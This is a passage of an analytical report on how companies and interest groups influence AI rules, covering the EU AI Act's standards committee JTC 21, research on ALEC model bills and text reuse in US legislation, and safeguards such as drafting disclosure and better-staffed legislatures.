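The committee has avoided at least one of these questions. The Act lets companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary. The committee wrote no standard for this rule. James Davenport, who leads one of its working groups, explains in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that the rule is a permission, not a requirement, and that the committee had neither precedents nor specific knowledge to draw on. He also asks how anyone could standardise a phrase like "strictly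 necessary". A vendor that wants to compare applicants by ethnicity must therefore decide for itself whether the law allows it. In 2026 the European Union extended the permission to employers and others who use high-risk systems, and to AI outside the high-risk category, under the same limits.

According to *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, the standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle such questions themselves, but if they wait for companies and rights groups to agree, that may never happen.

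The legislature had some excuse for leaving the matter open, since no single limit on inequality would suit hiring, exam marking and border control. It could still have stated which kinds of inequality matter most, or asked a public body to set limits for each use. A rejected applicant can sue under discrimination law whatever the standard requires, because the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act, but the vendor would probably offer its compliance with the standard as evidence in its favour.

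### Who sits on the committee and who pays

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they took part in the committee. It found 143, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees in the group.

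The sample is incomplete, because the Commission put the total at more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that self-reporting skewed its figures. But consultants looking for clients probably have more reason than civil servants to advertise this work on LinkedIn.

A later count seems to contradict this one. In March 2025 the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire. According to the Commission, the answers show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The results are on a private platform, and the Commission did not give the Ombudswoman a response rate.

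The two counts may be more consistent than they appear. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies. If the 29 people it left unclassified were mostly officials, and about ten of its consultants had described themselves as independent, most of its sample would also have come from outside industry. The dispute is therefore largely about whom consultants represent, which outsiders cannot settle because consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly.

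Neither count measures influence very well. An officer on one national committee told the investigators that about twenty people followed the work there and at most five wrote the text. A large company can also join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed by the national committee, but can influence it beforehand.

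Companies pay their employees to take part. Other experts usually cover their own travel and hotels, and national bodies charge membership fees. The EU partly makes up for this by funding four organisations that represent interests the standards bodies might otherwise neglect: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for trade unions, ECOS for the environment and SBS for small businesses. ANEC gets an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but this covers all their standards work, not just AI.

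None of the four has a vote, but they can influence the drafts considerably before voting starts. SBS leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. ETUC chairs the inclusiveness group, and ANEC has experts in every working group. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and describes the result as a gain for consumers. Other groups, such as the children's rights organisation 5Rights, also take part. Newcomers have a harder time, and one expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents.

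The Commission defends industry's role in writing standards on the grounds that the work needs technical expertise and that the companies that will use the standards should help write them. These are good reasons to include industry, but weaker reasons to let one company appear in several delegations, since its seventh employee is unlikely to add expertise that the first six lacked.

### Secrecy and the right to read the rules

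In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudswoman. It wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' employers, have consultants name their clients, and give the public access to the committee's minutes and working papers.

In an annex to the Commission's answer, CEN and CENELEC replied that their rules are public and that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. They said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Hallensleben had also published an overview of the work in progress, which he called highly unusual for a standards committee. However, the November 2025 edition of the newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), warns that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards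 body for details.

The critics have overstated one rule in the code of conduct. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as forbidding participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation, but the full sentence applies this only to people using meeting information that isn't in the official minutes. The rule resembles the common one that guests at a private discussion may repeat what they heard but not who said it, and it wouldn't prevent CEN and CENELEC from publishing a membership list.

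The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that makes AI. That is a fair objection to the ban, but publishing a list of members and their employers would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission answered only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model. These bodies earn money by selling standards, and publishing a list of names would hardly affect those sales.

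The finished standards are now easier to obtain. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 5 March 2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toy safety, and it had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The EU's Court of Justice held that the standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public's interest in reading the law outweighed those commercial interests. The court had already treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which also requires the Commission to monitor the drafting of such standards in detail.

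The 2024 ruling gives people a right to request a standard from the Commission, but it does not stop anyone from selling it. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 as a paid download. A rejected job applicant can still ask the Commission for a copy, which leaves her better off than she would be in an American state whose law cites a copyrighted ISO standard.

The Commission reads the ruling as applying only after citation, when a standard acquires its legal effect. On that view, drafts, minutes and lists of participants stay confidential while outsiders could still change the text. The Ombudswoman pointed out in April 2026 that the court had not decided whether such papers should be public. She closed the case on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration,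 because the Commission properly reviews the standards before approving them. She encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness and made non-binding suggestions.

### The dispute over ISO texts

European committees often adopt international standards instead of writing their own. By the end of 2023, 35 per cent of CEN's standards were direct adoptions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and 81 per cent of CENELEC's came from its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Companies that sell in many countries save money when those countries use the same standard.

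American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that several American state laws cite, for the AI Act's quality management duty. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the same subject. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable. In ISO's text, "risk" means risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Hallensleben added that the standard covers an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products.

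A 3-point gap between men and women might be a small organisational risk for the hiring vendor if few rejected applicants sue, but it could be a serious risk to the 30 additional women who would have been shortlisted at the men's rate. ISO/IEC 42001 does call for companies to assess effects on individuals, but an expert who worked on both committees said ISO's concept of risk would have let firms balance people's rights against profit.

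JTC 21 eventually went through the ISO text line by line, keeping what fitted and changing the rest. The argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year, but it led to a European standard that the Commission could approve. The question of whether to adopt an international text will come up again, since more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes letting the Commission require that only European bodies draft a given standard. This would remove the companies' head start at ISO, where consumer and labour groups have no automatic right to attend.

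### Why the standards were late, and who gained

CEN and CENELEC were originally due to deliver the standards by April 2025. The ISO dispute was one reason they missed the deadline. Another was that the Commission had requested standards before the Act's wording was final and then had to revise its request. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. At a meeting of more than 160 people in Norway in May, the Commission urged the committee to hurry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

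The Commission then proposed to delay the high-risk duties until it decided that standards or other help with compliance were available, as the newsletter's December 2025 edition reported. The latest start dates would have been December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Within those limits, a private committee could have influenced when a law took effect, and companies represented on it would have had a reason to work slowly. The European Parliament and Council (2026) dropped the link to standards and fixed the start at the latest dates. Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline for uses such as hiring. The duties will begin sixteen months later than first planned for those uses and a year later for AI in regulated products.

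Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies had deliberately slowed the committee because they preferred to do the work at ISO. The companies had a motive, but Corporate Europe Observatory offers no direct evidence, and the Commission's early request and late review explain part of the delay.

The postponement gave every vendor of high-risk systems more time. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so vendors have sixteen more months to launch hiring software that may be exempt. Small companies had the best claim to relief because, without standards, each would have had to work out for itself what the Act required, which a large firm can pay lawyers to do. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) describes the burden on AI start-ups,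 though Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI industry association. The people these systems assess lost the most, because they will wait longer for protections that the EU adopted in 2024.

Delay can also make a standard less useful if the technology changes in the meantime. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's performance measures, such as accuracy, suit AI agents badly. The meaning of accuracy is fairly clear for software that ranks job applicants, but much less clear for an agent that finds candidates, writes to them and arranges interviews, because a mistake at one step affects every later step.

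### The Commission's fallback

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late, fail to meet its request or deal poorly with fundamental rights. Following these specifications gives companies the same presumption of conformity as following a standard. Companies that don't follow them must show that their own solution is at least as good. Under the Act's introductory text, reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should first consider whether a delay is due to technical complexity.

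Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw would normally have the Commission set the rules itself on politically contested subjects. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports their argument that rich companies can shape technical standards to suit themselves, at the expense of the people affected. If the Commission decided how large a gap between men and women a hiring tool may show, voters would at least know whom to blame. The Commission would still need outside experts, many of them from the same companies, and it could come under the kind of pressure American firms applied over the code of practice.

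In February 2026 the Commission said that it had no plans for common specifications and might issue guidance to fill the gaps, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. If the standards on risk and bias reach the Commission in mid-2027 and fail its review, it will have about six months to write replacements before the duties begin, and companies will need part of that time to adapt their products.

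## What research shows about influence and capture

The suspicion that technology companies deliberately slowed the European standards committee rests on the companies' motive and what some insiders believed. Many claims about private influence over law are no better supported. A single case can show how a draft became a statute, but not how often legislators copy outside text or whether copying changes what becomes law. Researchers have to compare many bills or legislatures to find that out. Political scientists and journalists did most of this work before AI bills were common, and much of it concerns ALEC.

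### Legislators with little time copy more

In 1995 ALEC listed 231 new state laws that it said came from its model bills. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) combines this leaked list with a survey of legislators about how they spent their time. It tests whether legislators turn to business drafts when they lack the means to write their own bills. The comparison covers 49 states because Kentucky's legislature did not meet that year.

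The median state enacted three ALEC bills. A statistical model predicts about two in the state where legislators spent the largest share of their time studying and negotiating legislation, and 14 in the state where they spent the most time on campaigning, constituents' problems and local projects. Ideology made a smaller difference, with the model predicting eight bills for the most conservative state and three for the most liberal.

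Hertel-Fernandez also looked at individual sponsors in ten states, because a state average can hide which legislators do the copying. Conservatives and Republicans were much more likely to sponsor ALEC bills, and so were junior members without leadership posts, who have less help. He explains this with a theory that lobbyists mostly assist legislators who already agree with them. In the early 1990s ALEC said it answered 100 to 200 research requests from legislators a month, often within hours, and it also supplied witnesses for hearings. This help makes a business-friendly bill easier to pass than other bills, even if nobody changes their mind.

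His suggestion that low capacity and conservatism reinforce each other is weakly supported. He bases it on the gap between the least and most professional legislatures, which is eleven bills in the most conservative state and only three in the most liberal. But the estimated interaction between the two factors is 0.008, with a standard error of 0.049, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap is wider in conservative states mainly because the model works in proportions, and the same proportional difference amounts to more bills where the total is higher.

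The data also cover one year, and ALEC compiled the list itself. It had a reason to claim credit because it had told corporate members that "nowhere else can you get a return that high". Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that his documents don't settle what companies caused.

Jansa, Hansen and Gray reached a compatible result in 2019 when they compared the wording of laws on policies that had spread from state to state. Less professional legislatures, which have fewer staff, lower pay and shorter sessions, copied more text from states that had adopted the policies earlier. Because the study examined copying between states, a shortage of time and staff seems to encourage copying from any available source, whether or not a company wrote it.

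### How many copies, and how many laws

In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of copied legislation. The two newspapers used software to compare known model bills with nearly a million bills introduced in the fifty states and Congress over eight years. They found at least 10,000 near-complete copies, of which more than 2,100 became law. More than 4,000 of the copies benefited industry.

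In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin studied a longer period but only one business group, using nearly 1,000 of its leaked proposals. They trained software to recognise bills that shared the proposals' wording or underlying ideas.

| Source | Period | Bills counted | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC's own claim | 2009 | Based on ALEC models | 826 | 115 | 14% |
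| Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin | 1995–2013 | Wording or ideas of one group's proposals | 10,370 | 1,573 | 15% |
| USA Today and The Arizona Republic | Eight years to 2018 | Near-complete copies of any known model | Over 10,000 | Over 2,100 | About 21% |
| State Innovation Exchange | 2021 | All bills in an average state | 3,036 | 644 | 21% |

Bills copied from models make up roughly one in a hundred, and they seem to pass no more often than other bills. The comparison is rough, because the years differ and many model bills deal with contentious subjects, such as limits on lawsuits, where an ordinary bill might do worse. But it suggests that a model bill's main effect is to put a proposal before many legislatures at once, rather than to make it much more likely to pass. One of ALEC's models, which makes it harder for people with asbestos-related cancer to sue, appeared in at least 32 states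 and became law in 12.

The newspapers' method misses any bill whose sponsor reworded the model bill. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled taking ideas home from ALEC meetings, where he would "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine'". The count also includes bills that few people would object to, such as those making it easier for members of the military to vote.

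Some sponsors of copied bills did not know where the text came from. Reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors, and half said they knew that their bill came from a model. Twenty either didn't know the source or said they had written at least part of the text. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, had sponsored 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator, all but one as a co-sponsor. The bills came from liberal groups as well as from ALEC. Pennsylvania legislators recruit co-sponsors with short memos that leave out the bill's text and its author.

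### Industry influence on AI policy

In 2024, before any state had a law on frontier models, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande asked 17 experts on AI policy how the industry influences it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, and thirteen mentioned direct advocacy. Ten described companies' influence on academic research, and nine described control over information. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Their answers are informed impressions of what companies try to do. They are useful as a list of places to look, but the interviews could not establish how often the attempts work.

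In 2025, Yew and Judge argued that companies can use technical work on AI safety to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the companies control. California's SB 53 gives their argument some support because it largely wrote existing company practice into law. But it also made a voluntary practice a legal duty with penalties, so a safety argument that begins as a substitute for regulation can become the basis for it.

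Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, read about fifteen hours of testimony from six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, looking for industry's ideas in what legislators said. Three ideas recurred: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must build it so that American values prevail. Leach argues that senators adopted these ideas from industry witnesses but dropped the witnesses' qualifications. For example, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the company's current systems could not yet help cure cancer, while Senator Richard Blumenthal spoke of cancer cures as an existing use.

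Leach fairly warns that uncertain claims can come to be treated as fact, but her evidence that the ideas came from industry is thin. She pairs a remark by an executive of the chip maker Nvidia, that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, before the executive, who spoke at the third, and he could have picked the phrase up from almost anyone. Leach also concludes that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider limits on the companies, although he and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed in September 2023 that developers of advanced models should need a licence. No second reader checked how she sorted the testimony into themes, and she did not connect the themes to any law.

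The largest of these studies examines the written comments that a US federal agency normally has to invite and consider before it decides on a proposed rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests the theory of information capture, in which companies gain control by submitting more technical material than anyone else can produce or check. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal notices about AI. After removing short comments, duplicates and attachments, they kept 2,664 and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited.

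Companies cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. Comments from civil society groups, universities, governments and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as company comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. About half of the companies' comments cited the company's own work, but self-citation was no more common among companies than among other groups. Thirty-eight commenters, many of them universities and non-profits, accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations.

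Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory. That seems premature, because they compare comments of equal length, while the theory is about volume. By their measure, a company that sends 80 pages with 40 citations appears to offer less evidence than a university that sends five pages with ten, but the official has far more of the company's material to read. Companies may also leave the formal arguments to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did. A company that can get a meeting with the regulator also has less need to cite sources in its comment.

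The researchers call civil society groups "honest brokers" because these groups cited many kinds of sources. That label is generous, since an advocate can cite twenty studies that all support one side, and the researchers did not examine how commenters used their citations. They also could not measure the comments' effect, because many of the notices never led to a regulation.

Research on influence over other federal rules has produced mixed results. Tran and colleagues report that early studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence, while later studies with more data found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had more effect on final rules. A study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-funded groups in order to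 reject them, probably to protect the rule in court. Counting how often an agency mentions a company would therefore overestimate the company's influence.

### A template for school guidance

Text reuse in AI policy is easiest to see in the advice that states give to schools. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews all 1,539 pages of AI guidance from the education departments of 35 states and Puerto Rico. Of the 36 departments, 28 cited TeachAI, an initiative whose toolkit includes model guidance. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it.

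The researchers also counted 6,239 ten-word phrases that appeared in more than one document. This count makes the shared text seem more extensive than it is, because the phrases overlap, and a copied 100-word paragraph produces 91 of them. The 88 nearly identical sentences they found are a better indication of the scale.

Industry could have influenced these documents through Code.org, an education non-profit that large technology companies fund. Code.org helped launch TeachAI, which wrote the template. This does not establish that a company chose any of the words. A technology company presumably likes guidance that tells schools to prepare pupils for jobs using AI, as 86 per cent of the documents do, but many parents and teachers want the same thing.

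The contributor lists would not have revealed TeachAI's role. Of the 22 documents that credit anyone, 21 cite a non-profit organisation, but only seven list one as a contributor. Five list students as contributors, and none lists parents. The guidance doesn't bind schools, but many will follow it because they have no other guidance. Memon and colleagues disclose that their first author helped write Washington's guidance, which other states often cite.

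The researchers found almost no connection between a state's wealth, politics or population and the topics in its guidance. They tested which topics a state covered, not whether it had copied the text, so this doesn't contradict the finding that poorly resourced legislatures copy more. With only 36 documents, they could also have missed a modest connection.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Researchers usually start by looking for similar wording, but that alone doesn't show who influenced whom. Two states can publish the same sentence in their school guidance without either having read the other's document, because both took it from TeachAI's template. A researcher who didn't know about the template might conclude that one state had influenced the other. Google and Microsoft's identical request about the EU code is similarly hard to trace.

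It is harder to measure influence when legislators may have agreed with a group before it lobbied them. Suppose a conservative state senator introduces ALEC's bill against special taxes on AI, and it passes. If she had already planned to write much the same bill, ALEC saved her a few weeks of work, but if she would otherwise have spent the session on rural hospitals, ALEC changed the state's law. The text is identical in both cases, so a researcher would need to compare similar legislators who differed only in whether they had received the draft. That is difficult because legislators who join ALEC differ from those who don't in many other ways.

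Counts of copied bills miss influence that leaves no text, because they cover only bills that were introduced. If a company persuades a sponsor to leave independent audits out of a bill before she files it, there is nothing to compare. Californians can see that SB 53 once contained an audit requirement because the legislature publishes every version, but they could not see a requirement that was dropped in a private conversation before filing. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study most feared weak or missing regulation, the outcome that searches for copied text are worst at detecting.

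Researchers also depend on the documents that happen to become public. ALEC is the most studied group because its model bills leaked and it now publishes those it adopts. Nobody knows how many confidential drafts like Workday's or Anthropic's have never reached a reporter, so ALEC probably looks more exceptional than it is.

A record of what a company asked for, together with the drafts before and after, is much better evidence of influence than resemblance alone. Hawaii's file on its chatbot bill is such a record. Legislators may still have agreed with Google for their own reasons, but a critic can use the file to ask them about a particular clause, and they have to give a reason for it.

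### The case for outside drafters

Allison Anderman of the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control, defended outside drafting to the reporters who counted the copied bills, telling them, "This is how all laws are written". Legislators can't be experts in everything, and a group that has worked on a problem for years will often write a clearer bill than a newcomer. Regulators say they value such help. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

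This is a good argument for listening to companies but a weaker one for letting them write the text. An engineer can explain to a committee how a hiring tool ranks applicants without drafting the definition that decides whether the law covers the tool. Drafters need to know what companies can feasibly do, but a legislator can learn that by asking several companies to comment on a text someone else wrote.

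Dickinson and Ball disagree about what technology companies want from regulation. Dickinson argues that big firms promote rules that resemble their own internal practices, knowing that smaller rivals will find them hard to meet. His main example is California's 2018 privacy law, which legislators passed in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative funded by a wealthy property developer. They relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. Ball replies that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. He expects more trouble from doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who could press a central AI regulator to slow products that compete with them, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to check everything an AI system produces.

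Ball's warning about other professions deserves more attention than it usually gets, since a rule that protects lawyers from competition can look just like consumer protection. His claim about technology companies has weaker support. He cites an article on how Amazon avoided existing competition law, but a company can do that and still seek new barriers. There is also a prominent counterexample. In May 2023, at the first of the Senate hearings that Leach studied, Altman proposed that a new agency license the most capable AI systems, and critics immediately said this would protect OpenAI from newcomers. But he also said that new rules should not stop smaller companies and researchers, and Congress never enacted the idea.

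The American frontier laws fit Ball's view better than Dickinson's, because their main duties apply only to the largest developers. SB 53 gives start-ups a small advantage. But companies can also harm the public by weakening rules, such as audit requirements, even when they have no interest in excluding competitors. Most of the industry requests that researchers and journalists have documented in AI policy were for weaker rules.

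### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Giving legislatures more staff has the best evidence behind it, though all of it is observational. States with better-resourced legislatures enact fewer ALEC bills and copy less from one another. As an example of how staff can help, committee analysts in California noticed that the word "controlling" would let many hiring tools escape AB 2930, and others explained what injured people would lose under the liability shield in SB 813.

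The political scientist Lynda Powell, whose work Hertel-Fernandez discusses, argued that interest groups carry more weight in professional legislatures, because seats there are worth more, campaigns cost more and members need more donations. If both are right, extra staff would reduce the use of ready-made bills but leave donors' influence unchanged or even increase it. Staff who analyse bills would help most if members' donors had no say over the analysis.

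Requiring sponsors to disclose who drafted a bill takes fewer resources. A New Hampshire bill would have required this, according to *HB 245* (2017), a flyer from the advocacy group Granite State Progress. The group counted 30 ALEC bills in the state's 2011–2012 session, 16 of which became law. Labor Tribune's *Bill would require corporate group to disclose its activities* describes a Missouri proposal that went further. It would have required anyone who asks legislators to file a model bill to register as a lobbyist, and official bill summaries to mention the model.

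After learning where his 72 bills came from, Murt said he would reconsider his support for two of them. Almost all the other sponsors interviewed defended copying or had no opinion on it. This suggests that disclosure would change few sponsors' minds and would mainly help opponents and reporters, who could find out at once who wanted a bill. Dawn Penich-Thacker, who fought an ALEC-written school voucher programme in Arizona, told the Center for Public Integrity that she had no objection to outsiders writing bills as long as legislators said where they got them.

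A notice in the bill's file would not have reached Murt, who signed based on a memo, so the memo should name the drafter too. A sponsor who wanted to avoid the rule could reword the model bill, as Thompson did. A law that covered only model bills would also miss a company that supplied amendments to someone else's bill, as Google did in Hawaii.

There is less evidence for conflict-of-interest rules. Their value is clearest for expert witnesses. Mark Behrens, a lawyer, testified for ALEC's asbestos bill in at least 13 states. He co-chaired ALEC's task force on civil justice and was a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce. In several states nobody told legislators that he belonged to ALEC. The Colorado senator who called him as a witness said he hadn't known about Behrens's work for the Chamber. Colorado rejected the bill twice anyway, so declaring these interests might not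 have changed the outcome there, but it would have taken almost no effort. Excluding everyone with an interest would go much further and remove most of the people who know how AI systems work.

Paying for civil society groups to help write standards has plausible benefits, but there is little measured evidence of them. The EU funds consumer groups and unions to take part, and most evidence about the results comes from those groups and the standards bodies. Hertel-Fernandez told the Center for Public Integrity that progressive groups had failed to match ALEC because they had not invested in relationships with legislators. ALEC approaches new legislators soon after their election and meets them at the same events every year. If he is right, paying a consumer group to attend one consultation will achieve less than paying it to take part for five years.

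Published drafting histories would do more than the other safeguards to help researchers prove or disprove influence. Hawaii's public file on its chatbot bill lets anyone match a request to a change. Colorado's working group met in private, and outsiders can't tell which member asked for what in its 11 drafts. Members may refuse to offer concessions if their own supporters will read about them the next morning. Delaying publication until the group's final vote would largely solve that problem and still leave the legislature time to read the record. A published history would still miss requests that lobbyists made by telephone before the first draft.
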